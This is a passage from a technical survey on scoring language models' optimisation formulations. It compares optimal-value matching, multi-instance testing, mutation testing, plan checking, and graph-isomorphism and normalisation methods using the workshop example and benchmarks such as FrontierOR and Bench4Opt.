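Zhu and Xu counted a false acceptance only when a candidate matched the reference's optimal value and they could prove that its feasible set differed from the reference's. They had such a proof for only 13 candidates (6 from GPT-5.4, 4 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 from Qwen3.5). None of these 13 wrong candidates passed, but that is a much weaker result than showing that all 331 accepted candidates were correct. They proved that the feasible sets were equal for 233 candidates, so at least 98 of the accepted ones have no proof either way.

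The result of 0 out of 13 is some evidence that real errors pass less often than mutants. If each of the 13 had independently had a 23.8% chance of keeping the correct value, the chance that none did would be about 3%. But the 13 may not be independent, since the same problem could appear up to six times (in two wordings for each of three language models). They may also be untypical, because Zhu and Xu could prove that two feasible sets differ only for problems with at most seven variables and no yes-or-no decisions. The proof required ruling out every permitted way of matching the candidate's variables to the reference's.

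There is another reason for doubt in the published counts. The 109 candidates with a proven difference are the sum of the 13 with different feasible sets, the 95 with different optimal values and the 1 that ranked two plans differently. If the 109 are separate candidates, as Zhu and Xu describe them, these groups don't overlap, so Zhu and Xu did not prove a different optimal value for any of the 13. For each of those 13, the value-matching program must have either returned "not equal" or given no answer, as it did for 166 of the 686.

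This program may report "not equal" even when the true optimal values are the same. Zhu and Xu call it solver-based in one place and an "LP-relaxation" baseline in another. An LP relaxation drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers, which can change the optimal value. If x must be a whole number, the constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 1.5 allow the same choices, but the largest relaxed value of x is 1 under the first and 1.5 under the second.

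In one problem with five yes-or-no variables, Zhu and Xu checked all 32 possible assignments and proved that a candidate from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same feasible set and optimal value as the reference. The value-matching program still returned "not equal". If it also compared relaxed values for some of the 13 candidates, an ordinary comparison of optimal values might have accepted them. Solving all 13 and their references with every whole-number requirement in place would show whether it would have.

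## Scoring on several instances with a reference formulation

A candidate formulation that omits the workshop's sales limit gives the correct optimal value when a bookshelf earns $30 but the wrong one when it earns $60. An evaluator who has a reference formulation can catch the omission by solving both formulations on more than one set of numbers and comparing the results.

The problem text has to state which quantities can vary, and the language model has to write a program that reads them from a file or takes them as function arguments. The evaluator generates new data, runs both the candidate program and the reference formulation on it, and compares the solver's status and the optimal value on each instance. A single mismatch is enough to reject the candidate. The reference formulation produces the new answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand. Xiao and colleagues list three benchmarks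 that keep the data separate from the text. These contain 1,122 problems in total, and an evaluator could supply new data for them without rewriting any descriptions.

A correct candidate will match the optimal value of a correct reference in the same units on every instance, so adding instances does not penalise it. But if the reference lacks a constraint that is slack on the original data, a correct candidate will pass the usual test and fail on new instances where that constraint binds. Errors in the reference therefore matter more when scoring uses several instances, and if several language models agree with each other but not with the reference, someone should reread the reference.

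### Instances without an optimal value

New data can make a problem infeasible, unbounded or too slow to solve. The rules in this table are derived from what each solver status means, not taken from a published protocol.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | Compare the values |
| Optimal | Infeasible | Reject, because the candidate forbids plans that the text allows |
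| Optimal | Unbounded | Reject, probably for a missing limit |
| Infeasible | Optimal or unbounded | Reject, because the candidate allows plans that the text forbids |
| Infeasible | Infeasible | No mismatch, but little evidence |
| Either one timed out | Any | Undecided, unless the solvers' bounds settle it |

Two formulations can be infeasible for different reasons. If the workshop must deliver 10 bookshelves but has no machine hours, no plan exists whether or not the candidate includes the sales limit. An evaluator should therefore not count such an instance as a pass for the candidate.

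Carelessly generated random data often make instances infeasible. Wang and colleagues generated five random instances for each problem in Bench4Opt, their set of 394 problems with separate data, and infeasibility prevented a comparison of values for more than 60% of the formulations. They treat this as a weakness of solver-based scoring. The data are probably part of the cause, since demands drawn independently of capacities will often exceed them. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a plan first and then setting every limit so that the plan satisfies it.

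Of the pairs of formulations that Wang and colleagues could compare, 5.89% gave inconsistent results across the five instances, presumably because the values agreed on some and differed on others. They count this against the method too. But if an evaluator rejects on any mismatch, these pairs make extra instances worthwhile, because it could have accepted them after testing only one.

A run that times out can still show that a candidate formulation is wrong. A solver that stops early usually returns the value of the best plan found so far and a bound that no plan can beat. Suppose the correct profit is $5,700. If the solver has found a plan worth $5,900 under the candidate formulation, the candidate is wrong. If it has found $5,600 with a bound of $5,800, the candidate's optimum could still be $5,700. The evaluator can then try a smaller instance or record the case as undecided, since scoring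 it as a failure would penalise correct formulations that are slow to solve.

### Which numbers to change

Small changes to the original data often don't reveal the omitted constraint. Changing the bookshelf profit by up to 10% keeps it between $27 and $33, below the $50 profit on desks, so the plan still contains no bookshelves. The bookshelf profit has to rise by two-thirds, to $50, before the omission can show.

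To expose a missing limit, the evaluator should usually change whatever keeps the plan from reaching it. For the sales limit, this means changing the profits. For the mine's pollution limit, the evaluator can either increase the amount of water or lower the limit. Changes large enough to reverse the ranking of products or suppliers are especially useful.

Raising the bookshelf profit to $60 doesn't expose a candidate that includes the sales limit but always sets it to 70, ignoring the data, as long as the true limit is still 70. If the evaluator also lowers the limit to 40, the correct plan is 60 desks and 40 bookshelves for $5,400, while the candidate returns $5,700. Each number has to change on some instance where it affects the answer. It also helps to keep the numbers distinct, since a candidate that has swapped two limits will pass whenever they are equal.

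The new data must still be admissible. A percentage can't exceed 100, and a minimum order shouldn't exceed the maximum. In the earlier purchasing example, an evaluator who draws a negative price would reject the candidate with the constraint "at least 100 units" because of a case the company may never meet.

### How many random instances it takes

Suppose the evaluator draws the bookshelf profit uniformly between $20 and $60 and keeps the other numbers fixed. The omission changes the optimal value whenever the profit exceeds $50, which happens in a quarter of draws. The probability that five independent draws all fail to reveal the omission is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. With eleven draws, it falls to about 4%.

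If one random instance exposes an omission with probability p, then n independent instances all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows what this implies for scoring.

| Chance that one instance exposes the omission | Chance that five all miss it | Instances needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

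The value of p depends on how the evaluator draws the data as well as on the constraint. If the evaluator draws both profits from the range $20 to $60, bookshelves earn more than desks half the time, and p rises to 50%. Varying more numbers can also lower p. Suppose the desk profit stays at $50 while the machine hours vary between 40 and 120. The omission then shows only if the bookshelf profit exceeds $50 and the machine hours exceed 70, which happens in about 16% of draws.

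Random sampling works badly for constraints that rarely affect the plan, because they usually matter only when several conditions hold at once. A warehouse's storage limit might matter only when a large delivery arrives, sales are low and the overflow site is full. If each of these has a one in four chance and they are independent, one instance in 64 exposes the omission, and the evaluator needs 191 instances for a 95% chance of catching it. The limit may still be important to the firm, which most needs a workable plan in weeks like that.

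Benchmarks usually generate their instances once and reuse them. If omitting a constraint doesn't change the optimal value on any of the five stored instances, the benchmark will miss that omission in every language model that makes it, so testing more models doesn't average out the error. Drawing new instances for each evaluation would avoid this, but it would make scores from different evaluations harder to compare.

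### Choosing instances by deleting constraints

An evaluator who has the reference formulation knows which constraints a candidate could omit, and can design data to catch each omission. The method below derives from the earlier condition for when an omission changes the optimal value.

A benchmark designer can delete one constraint from the reference and solve the reduced formulation on the instances collected so far. If its value or status differs from the full reference's on any of them, the set already detects that omission. If not, the designer looks for an instance where it does differ and adds it to the set. The designer then restores the constraint and repeats the test with the next one, until the set detects every omission that can do harm.

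For the workshop, three instances are enough. The table shows the value of the full reference and of each reduced version.

| Data | Full reference | No limit on hours | No sales limit | Desks can be negative | Bookshelves can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $5,000 | Unbounded | $5,000 | $5,000 | Unbounded |
| Bookshelf profit of $60 | $5,700 | Unbounded | $6,000 | $5,700 | $5,700 |
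| Bookshelf profit of $60, only 60 hours | $3,600 | Unbounded | $3,600 | $3,700 | $3,600 |

Catching all four omissions in this problem takes at least three instances. By the earlier bound of one detectable omission per variable, a solvable instance can catch at most two of the four. With positive profits, one of those is always the limit on hours, so each instance can catch at most one of the other three. By the same bound, a linear program with 10 variables and 40 constraints needs at least four solvable instances if all 40 omissions matter.

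A new instance can be chosen deliberately to expose a missing constraint. Suppose the deleted constraint is an upper limit in a maximisation problem. We can maximise its left-hand side subject to the remaining constraints. If the maximum exceeds the limit, an instance with that left-hand side as its objective will expose the omission, because the full reference can't exceed the limit and the reduced version can. For the sales limit, this objective means a profit of $1 per bookshelf and zero per desk. The correct value is then 70, but the reduced version returns 100. If a desk profit of zero isn't allowed, the result still suggests raising the bookshelf profit relative to the desk profit.

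Li and Hai use another kind of extreme instance, setting a capacity to zero or a requirement to a very large number and checking whether the reference becomes infeasible. If it does, a correct candidate must become infeasible too, but one that omits the constraint will still return a plan. Suppose the workshop has promised a customer 10 bookshelves. With a bookshelf sales limit of zero, the reference has no feasible plan, while a candidate without the limit returns 90 desks and 10 bookshelves. The test doesn't work in the original workshop, which has no promised order, because making no bookshelves satisfies a limit of zero.

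Deleting some constraints never changes the optimal value, because the remaining constraints imply them for all admissible data. Failing to find an instance where the value changes doesn't prove that the deleted constraint is implied, so the evaluator must either prove that it is or decide to stop looking.

A set built this way also catches most combinations of omissions. In a maximisation problem, removing another constraint can only raise the optimal value or leave it unchanged, so an instance that exposes one omission will also expose a candidate that omits other constraints as well. The exception is a pair of constraints that each make the other redundant on all admissible data. Omitting either one doesn't change the optimal value, but omitting both may, so the evaluator has to test deleting them together.

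Errors other than omissions can still go undetected. If the bookshelf profit is $60, a candidate that omits the sales limit and also uses 95 machine hours instead of the 100 in the data returns 95 × 60 = $5,700, the correct value. Comparing solver results also cannot detect an added constraint that is inactive on every instance the evaluator tries, as Li and Hai prove.

### Mutation testing

Software testers judge a set of tests in a similar way, by running it on mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate errors. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it, and a surviving mutant shows where the tests need strengthening. Here the instances are the tests, and each copy of the reference formulation with a constraint deleted is a mutant. The evaluator can also add mutants with wrong coefficients, swapped limits or reversed inequalities.

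*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) brings mutation testing to optimisation and derives a lower bound on its success rate. If a linear program has m constraints and d of them bind at the optimal plan, a test detects a random change to a single constraint with probability at least d/m. In the original workshop, two of the four constraints bind, so the bound is 50%.

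The bound assumes that changing any binding constraint makes the old optimal plan infeasible. This is reasonable in Zadorojniy and colleagues' example, where a limit of 8 becomes 7. It is never true of an omission, because deleting a constraint can't make a feasible plan infeasible. In the earlier version of the workshop with 200 planks of wood, three of the five constraints bind, so d/m is 60%. But deleting either the hours limit or the planks limit leaves the optimal value unchanged, and the only one of the five constraints whose deletion changes it is the rule that the number of bookshelves can't be negative. An evaluator who is worried about missing constraints therefore can't rely on the bound.

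Zadorojniy and colleagues also argue that single errors are the hardest to detect. Their proof assumes that if the tests detect a mutant, they will still detect it when it gains another error. The candidate with no sales limit and 95 machine hours is a counterexample to that assumption.

In their experiment, language models wrote the tests from the problem text, along with an auxiliary formulation to run them on and one mutant of that formulation per run. They ran this twice on each of about 100 NLP4LP problems. The tests killed 76% of the mutants when OpenAI's o1-preview wrote everything, and 69% when GPT-4o wrote the auxiliary formulation. With about 200 mutants in each setting, their own error formula gives a margin of nearly 10 points at 95% confidence, so the difference could be due to chance. The planned mutations altered values or the logic of constraints, so these rates are weak evidence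 of how well the tests detect omitted constraints.

They then ran the o1-preview tests on nine formulations from the other setting, chosen because their results differed from NLP4LP's stored solutions. On inspection, seven of the nine were correct. The tests passed five of these and failed the other two. The tests also failed both wrong formulations, one with a reversed inequality and one that lacked a whole-number requirement. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate, but seven correct formulations gave results that differed from the stored solutions, so an evaluator should check a reference before using it to generate more answers.

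### Checking the plan as well as the value

An evaluator can also take the plan the candidate's solver returns, test it against every reference constraint, and recompute its objective value with the reference's formula. The problem text then has to specify how the program should print the plan, so that the evaluator can tell what each number represents.

This check can catch an omitted constraint when plans tie for the optimal value. In the workshop with equal profits, the candidate without the sales limit fails if its solver returns 100 bookshelves and passes if it returns 100 desks. The check also catches the earlier candidate whose missing sales limit and wrong bookshelf profit cancelled out, because its plan has 100 bookshelves.

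This scoring also avoids some false rejections. A candidate that works in cents prints the same plan as one that works in dollars, and the evaluator computes the plan's value in the reference's units, so the candidate's choice of units doesn't affect its score. The solver can also return any of several tied plans without penalty, whereas the OptiBench of Yang and colleagues compares the variables with one stored plan.

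But the check still misses the omission of a slack constraint. At the original profits, the candidate's plan of 100 desks satisfies the omitted sales limit. By the earlier condition, a candidate's plan satisfies the omitted constraint whenever the omission leaves the optimal value unchanged and the reduced problem has only one optimal plan. So if a candidate's only error is an omission, checking its plan on one instance adds to an exact comparison of values only when several plans tie for optimal, and it does not replace testing on new data.

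Checking feasibility alone would also be too weak, because a plan can obey every rule and still be poor. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to solve 200 problems directly, without a formulation or solver. On the facility-location problems, 85% of the answers were feasible on average, but none came within 0.1% of the best value.

The reference constraints must contain only what the text requires. People often add symmetry-breaking constraints, which rule out duplicate plans to help the solver. With two identical machines, for example, a formulation might require the first to do at least as much work as the second. This doesn't change the optimal value, but a checker that enforces it will reject a valid plan in which the second machine does more work. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) had to correct some reference formulations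 from an earlier version of the benchmark for this reason.

### Benchmarks with several instances or checkers

DCP-Bench-Open contains 164 problems about discrete choices, such as schedules and puzzles. Only 54 have an objective to maximise or minimise. The rest ask for any solution that satisfies the constraints, so there is no optimal value to compare and the evaluator has to check the solution itself. Michailidis and colleagues collected several instances for 23 of the problems, 167 in all. For each of these problems, the prompt includes one instance. The others, which may differ in size or structure as well as in their numbers, are hidden from the language model.

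They define three scores. The first counts a problem as solved if the program is right on the instance in the prompt, which they call an optimistic upper bound. The strictest requires it to be right on every instance. The third gives partial credit for the share of instances solved. They report significantly lower accuracy on the strictest score. The drop doesn't measure only omitted constraints, since a program can also fail on a hidden instance because it assumed a fixed size or ran out of time.

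Partial credit is too generous to a candidate that omits a constraint. A candidate that fails on one instance in eight would get 87.5% of the marks for that problem, even though the one failure proves it wrong.

*FrontierOR* (2026) is a benchmark of 180 tasks taken from published operations research. Each task has one tiny instance and five large ones, and half of the tasks have roughly 40,000 variables or more. The language model receives a description and the input and output formats, then writes a program of any kind, with or without a solver. The program must first return a feasible plan within 10% of the best value on the tiny instance. On the large instances, a hidden checker tests every required constraint and recomputes the objective from the plan. The main quality score requires a feasible plan no more than 1% worse than the reference program's.

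| Benchmark | Problems | Instances | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCP-Bench-Open | 164 | 167 across 23 problems, one for each of the others | A feasible plan, with the optimal value if there is one |
| FrontierOR | 180 | One tiny and five large per problem | A feasible plan within 1% of the reference value, or better |
| ConstraintBench | 200 | One per problem | A feasible plan within 0.1% of the optimal value |

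The checker is important in *FrontierOR* because a 1% tolerance on the value alone would accept some serious omissions, such as the workshop's missing sales limit when the bookshelf profit is $51. The true optimum is also often unknown. For 471 of the 900 large instances, the reference solver ran for an hour without proving its plan optimal, and the median remaining gap between plan and bound was 24.3%. A candidate that returns a better value than the reference might have found a better plan or dropped a constraint, and only checking the plan can show which.

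Claude Fable 5 did best of the 12 language models. Its programs returned feasible plans on 69% of the large instances and met the quality score on 60%. LLaMA-4-Maverick reached 9% and 8%. Typical mistakes included omitting capacity limits and the flow-conservation rules that require whatever enters a point in a network to leave it. Errors in specifying constraints were the largest category for several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, where they made up 39.1% of the labelled errors.

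These feasibility rates are still weak evidence of how often programs omit constraints, because a program also fails if it finds no plan in time. When five strong language models received the mathematical formulation along with the text for 50 of the tasks, their average feasibility went from 49% to 46%. If missing constraints had caused most of the failures, writing them out should have raised feasibility.

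A checker can lack a constraint and so accept plans that violate it. The developers ran each checker on the reference solutions, but a checker that is too lenient passes that test easily. Fifteen researchers therefore compared the checkers and reference programs with the source papers. They found errors including missing constraints in the reference code and checks that were incomplete or tested nothing. Each task needed two or three rounds of repair on average. The developers acknowledge that a few fixed instances may not cover the conditions a program would meet in use.

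### Hard-coded data and solver time

Many programs can't take new data. When the problem text contains the numbers, a language model may copy them into the code, and the program then returns the old answer for every new instance. Such a program is correct for the instance it was given, so it is unfair to call it wrong unless the prompt asked for a program that reads its data. Putting new numbers in the text and asking the language model again gets around this, but it produces a different formulation and leaves the original untested.

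Li and Hai prevent most hard-coding with a restricted format. A language model first lists every quantity in the text and gives it a label. The formulation may then refer to quantities only by their labels, with exceptions for structural constants such as 0 and 1 and special treatment for percentages. An evaluator who uses ordinary code instead has to say in the prompt which numbers can change. Otherwise a candidate might reasonably hard-code the 24 hours in a day or a legal limit, and fail on data where that number is different.

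Solver time grows with the number of instances, and a few slow programs account for most of it. In EfficientOpt, Li and colleagues found that the slowest tenth of runs took roughly 70% of the solver time on correctly solved tasks. On one task, GPT-5.5's formulation took about 236 times as long as the experts' to reach the same value. Industrial problems can take far longer to solve. Wang and colleagues sampled problems from MIPLIB, a public library of difficult instances, and even those in its "easy" category took a solver about an hour each.

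Most of this solving time is avoidable when the aim is to find missing constraints. An omission shows only when the missing constraint affects the plan, and a well-chosen instance with just a few products or depots can often ensure that it does. For their tests on several instances, Michailidis and colleagues kept only those that their reference programs solve in under five seconds. An evaluator can also run the quickest instances first and stop at the first mismatch, so that only candidates that pass all of these are run on the slow ones.

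## Comparing the written structure of two formulations

Solving a candidate formulation on more data exposes a missing constraint only if the constraint changes the optimal value in at least one instance. An evaluator with a reference formulation can also look for the constraint in what the language model wrote. In the workshop example, the reference contains a sales limit and the candidate doesn't, and an evaluator can see this whatever the profit on a bookshelf. But two correct formulations can also be written differently.

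### Matching declarations

The organisers of NL4OPT scored candidates by canonical accuracy, which compares declarations. A declaration is either the objective or one constraint. In the formula that Zhai and colleagues give, FN is the number of reference declarations that match nothing in the candidate, FP is the number of candidate declarations that match nothing in the reference, and D is the number of declarations in the reference:

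canonical accuracy = 1 − min(FP + FN, D) / D

Taking the minimum keeps the score from falling below zero when a candidate has many wrong declarations.

The workshop has three declarations, not counting the rules against negative numbers: the profit, the limit on hours and the sales limit. A candidate that omits the sales limit has FN = 1 and FP = 0, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Zhai and colleagues judge formulations to be different if the score is below 100%, so this method catches the omission whatever the data.

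Suppose another candidate includes all three declarations but measures machine time in half-hours, writing 2x + 2y ≤ 200. In a literal comparison, this constraint matches nothing in the reference, and the reference's machine-time constraint matches nothing in the candidate. FP and FN are therefore both 1, and the score is 33%, half that of the faulty candidate, even though this formulation is correct.

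### Constraint precision and recall

*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) scores missing and invented constraints separately. Constraint recall is the share of the reference's constraints that appear in the candidate, and constraint precision is the share of the candidate's constraints that appear in the reference. Counting the two non-negativity constraints, the workshop candidate has three of the four reference constraints and no others, so its recall is 75% and its precision is 100%.

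In a ComplexOR problem about assigning aircraft to routes, a language model's formulation had the correct constraints on availability and demand. It lacked the capacity constraint and the requirement that the variables be yes-or-no choices, and it added a rule that they can't be negative. Its recall was 2/4 and its precision 2/3, yet its optimal value matched the reference exactly. Recall reveals the omissions because it doesn't depend on which constraints affect the best plan.

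The precision score is too harsh here. A yes-or-no variable is never negative, so the added rule forbids nothing that the reference allows.

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 Instruct and DeepSeek Math on four problems with six styles of prompt. They conclude that solution quality depends mainly on high constraint recall and on constraints that behave numerically like those in the reference formulation. This conclusion rests on only four problems, and the aircraft example shows that a formulation with 50% constraint recall can still match the optimal value exactly.

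A high recall can also hide a serious error. A candidate with 39 of 40 constraints has a recall of 97.5%, even if the missing one is the budget constraint. To catch every omission, the evaluator has to require 100% recall, but that also rejects a correct candidate whose only missing constraint is implied by the others.

### Turning a formulation into a graph

Matching declarations is awkward when the candidate uses different names or a different order. One solution is to represent each instance as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each variable and each constraint is a node. An edge joins a variable to each constraint it appears in and is labelled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. The graph is bipartite because edges only join variables to constraints.

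In the workshop problem's graph, the node for desks has the label "continuous, profit 50" and the node for bookshelves has "continuous, profit 30". Both labels also record that the variable can't be negative. The node for the hours constraint has the label "≤ 100", and the node for the sales limit has "≤ 70". Three edges, all with coefficient 1, join desks to hours, bookshelves to hours and bookshelves to the sales limit. The candidate's graph lacks the "≤ 70" node and its edge.

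Two graphs are isomorphic if reordering the nodes of one makes it identical to the other. No known algorithm checks this quickly for every pair of graphs, so evaluators use the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which is fast but sometimes inconclusive. In each round, every node gets a new label that combines its old label with those of its neighbours and the coefficients on the edges between them. The test stops when a round no longer separates any nodes that shared a label. If the two graphs end up with different collections of labels, they are not isomorphic.

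| Node | Neighbours in the reference | Neighbours in the candidate | When the labels first differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | Bookshelves | No such node | At the start |
| Bookshelves | Hours, sales limit | Hours | Round 1 |
| Hours | Desks, bookshelves | Desks, bookshelves | Round 2 |
| Desks | Hours | Hours | Round 3 |

In this example, the two graphs differ before the first round because one is missing a node. The relabelling matters when the number of constraints is right. If the candidate had applied the limit of 70 to desks instead of bookshelves, both graphs would start with the same four labels. After one round, the "≤ 70" node would have a neighbour with profit 50 in one graph and 30 in the other.

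Zhai and colleagues also mention a less strict measure, graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Restoring the missing sales limit would mean adding a node and an edge.

### When the test is exact

Two graphs with different collections of labels must differ, but graphs that aren't isomorphic can also have identical collections. Suppose a manager wants to choose as many of six people as possible, and there are six pairs who refuse to work together. In one version the refusals form a ring, with each person refusing to work with the two beside them, and in the other they form two separate triangles. Each person belongs to two pairs in both versions, so the six variables share a label in every round, as do the six constraints, and the test can't distinguish the versions. The manager can choose three people from the ring but only two from the triangles,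 so comparing optimal values would catch an error that the graph test misses.

Wang and colleagues designed ORGEval to avoid such mistakes. It relies on a condition they call symmetric decomposability, which applies to the nodes that share a label with another node after the relabelling. These nodes must divide into groups with no edges between them, and each group must contain exactly one node with each of the shared labels. They prove that if two instances both meet this condition and have identical collections of labels, their graphs are isomorphic.

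The workshop meets the condition because all its labels are unique. A problem of packing two items of different sizes into three identical bins also meets it. Each bin forms a group of four nodes: its capacity constraint, the variable for whether it is in use, and one variable for each item. The groups connect only through the two constraints that each item must go into exactly one bin, and these constraints have unique labels. The ring of six people fails the condition because every variable has edges to two constraints with the same label, which can't both be in its group.

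Coincidences in the data, such as the two items having the same size, can also break the condition. Wang and colleagues prove that this has probability 0 if every variable has at least one coefficient drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

ORGEval puts the same data into both formulations, builds their graphs and relabels them. It accepts the candidate if the labels agree and the candidate meets the condition. It rejects any candidate that fails the condition, which is safe because the reference meets it and any isomorphic copy would too.

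The evaluator repeats the comparison on five random sets of data, because a candidate that always uses a sales limit of 70 has the same graph as the reference when the limit is 70. The missing constraint doesn't have to affect the optimal value on these data, and the instances needn't be feasible, because the evaluator doesn't solve them. ORGEval took 32 seconds on the MIPLIB problems that no solver has solved, which had about 17,000 variables and constraints on average.

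ORGEval gave the same verdict on all five sets of data for every formulation in the experiment. This consistency does not show that the verdicts are correct, since a test that rejected every formulation would be equally consistent.

*Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* is the later version of the work, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Its abstract limits the guarantee to instances that meet the condition and uses the term "formulation isomorphism" for the tested relation. This is more accurate than "equivalence" because the proof concerns only whether two formulations have the same structure.

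### Scores on Bench4Opt

Wang and colleagues built Bench4Opt to use with ORGEval. Zhu and Xu grouped its 394 entries into 197 problems, each with a structured description that spells out the variables and constraints in words and a shorter, unstructured one. They found that four of the references contain quadratic terms, which the graph cannot record as Wang and colleagues define it.

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest score, 54.82%, which is also the top score reported in the 2026 abstract. All eight language models scored 10 to 17 percentage points higher on the structured descriptions. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A structured description specifies which variables to use, so a correct answer is more likely to have the reference's structure.

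The same doubt applies to the comparison between reasoning models and the others. The three reasoning models (o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) scored between 47% and 48%, below the other five. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning. But the reasoning models might also have written correct formulations with an unusual structure more often, and the score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

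### How many correct formulations the graph test rejects

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran a generic Weisfeiler-Lehman test and declaration matching on pairs of formulations with known relationships. The pairs come from a dataset in which Zhai and colleagues rewrote NLP4LP problems in specific ways.

| Change to the formulation | Right verdict | Graph test correct | Declaration matching correct |
|---|---|---|---|
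| Rename variables and parameters | Accept | 243 of 243 | 224 of 243 |
| Rescale the objective | Accept | 243 of 243 | 0 of 243 |
| Binary substitution of variables | Accept | 63 of 234 | 58 of 234 |
| Add slack variables | Accept | 51 of 243 | 42 of 243 |
| Linear substitution of variables | Accept | 51 of 243 | 0 of 243 |
| Move the objective into a constraint | Accept | 0 of 243 | 0 of 243 |
| Delete constraints inactive at the optimum | Reject | 243 of 243 | 243 of 243 |
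| Use an unrelated formulation | Reject | 232 of 243 | 243 of 243 |
| Use an unrelated problem with no objective | Reject | 243 of 243 | 243 of 243 |

The graph test and declaration matching both caught all 243 deletions of inactive constraints, the omissions that optimal-value matching is most likely to miss. But the graph test also rejected 798 of the 1,449 equivalent formulations (55%), and declaration matching rejected 78%.

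A candidate formulation of the workshop problem can lead to the same production plans as the reference but have a different graph. It can replace y ≤ 70 with y + s = 70 and s ≥ 0, where the slack variable s measures the unused part of the limit. It can move the objective into a constraint by maximising a new variable z subject to z = 50x + 30y. It can also make a linear substitution, using the total number of items, t = x + y, in place of the number of desks.

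The graph in this comparison seems to contain less detail than ORGEval's. Rescaling the objective changes the profit in each variable's label, so ORGEval should reject a rescaled formulation, but the generic test accepted all 243 rescaled cases. ORGEval would probably reject more of the equivalent formulations than the generic test did.

These are deliberate rewrites, so the 55% doesn't estimate how often the test rejects correct formulations written by language models. Zhu and Xu provide better evidence on that, because they applied their own implementation of ORGEval's approach, not the official one, to the candidates in *ModelEquivBench*.

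| Language model | Candidates with a proven equal feasible set | Of these, rejected by the graph test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 108 | 25 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 (20%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 84 | 18 (21%) |

Some of these 51 rejections may be right, because two formulations can have the same feasible set but different objectives. At least one is wrong, because the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 candidate with five yes-or-no variables also matches the reference's objective and optimal solutions. The same language model's answer to the other description of that problem had the same proven properties, and the graph test accepted it.

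The rate for all correct candidates could be higher than these figures. Zhu and Xu could prove two feasible sets equal only when the candidate had the same number of variables as the reference, so the table contains no candidates that added slack variables or moved the objective into a constraint.

Wang and colleagues would not call all such rejections errors. They require a formulation to follow the text closely, and they count one with added slack variables as different because the variables change its direct physical meaning. They acknowledge that this is stricter than usual practice in operations research. The stricter standard could suit a course that teaches students to write a particular formulation, but it understates how well a language model serves a firm that wants a workable plan.

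If the reference is correct and the graphs are isomorphic on suitably varied data, the candidate is almost certainly correct, and the evaluator has established this without solving either formulation. A mismatch only shows that the candidate needs another check.

### Normalising the formulations first

An evaluator can reduce false rejections by putting both formulations into a standard form before comparing them. Writing every inequality with ≤ and scaling its largest coefficient to 1 turns 2x + 2y ≤ 200 back into x + y ≤ 100. The evaluator can also turn variable bounds into constraints. Solver software lets a user enter y ≤ 70 as a property of the variable, which leaves the graph without a node for the sales limit and makes a correct candidate appear to omit that limit.

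The evaluator can also eliminate variables that an equation defines. Since s = 70 − y and s can't be negative, removing s gives y ≤ 70 again. Substituting 50x + 30y for z restores the original objective. Slack variables and moved objectives account for 435 of the 798 false rejections in Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's comparison. If elimination corrected all 435, the false rejection rate would fall from 55% to 25%.

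Removing redundant constraints goes further. If no equation confines a linear program's feasible set to a hyperplane, the constraints left after this step are unique apart from their scale, so two formulations with the same variables and feasible set reduce to the same list. Of the 173 problems that Zhu and Xu used, 112 are linear programs without integer variables, so this step might remove many of the 51 rejections.

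Removing redundant constraints before the comparison can also hide an omission. The sales limit is redundant on the instance with 60 machine hours, so the evaluator would delete it from the reference, and a candidate that omits it would match. The verdict would again depend on the instance's data, a dependence that comparing structure was supposed to avoid. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to test several instances, or remove only the constraints that the others imply for all admissible data.

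Whole-number variables cause a different difficulty. Suppose a firm can choose at most one of three projects, with yes-or-no variables a, b and c. One formulation has three pairwise inequalities, a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1, while another has only a + b + c ≤ 1. They allow the same four choices, but no rescaling turns one into the other. Experts often add constraints of the second kind to speed up the solver. If a candidate contains all four inequalities, removing redundant ones leaves only a + b + c ≤ 1. If the reference contains only the pairwise inequalities, none of them is redundant, so the two normalised formulations have no inequality in common.

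Wang and colleagues give an example of a wrong formulation that may in fact be correct. The problem is to open facilities so that at least one serves each customer, and the version they call wrong requires at least 0.5. If each facility either serves a customer or doesn't, the number serving that customer is a whole number, so at least 0.5 means at least 1. Rounding 0.5 up to 1 would make the two constraints match, but finding every constraint that the whole-number requirement implies can be as hard as solving the problem.

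None of these rules helps with a linear substitution. If t is the total number of items, the workshop's problem is to maximise 50t − 20y subject to t ≤ 100, y ≤ 70, y ≥ 0 and t ≥ y. This formulation has no variable to eliminate and no redundant constraint. To recognise it as correct, the evaluator has to find the equation t = x + y, which connects its variables to the reference's.

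## Proving that two formulations are equivalent

The rewritten workshop problem uses the total number of items, t, and the number of bookshelves, y. An evaluator who knows that t = x + y can easily compare it with the reference formulation. Substituting x + y for t turns the objective 50t − 20y into 50x + 30y, t ≤ 100 into x + y ≤ 100, and t ≥ y into x ≥ 0, which gives the reference formulation.

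A rule like this, which converts solutions of one formulation into solutions of another, is called a mapping. Even with the right mapping, a correct candidate may not match the reference exactly, because it may enforce the same requirements through different constraints. The evaluator then has to prove that the differences don't matter, and whether they matter depends on what the two formulations are supposed to share.

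### What equivalence can mean

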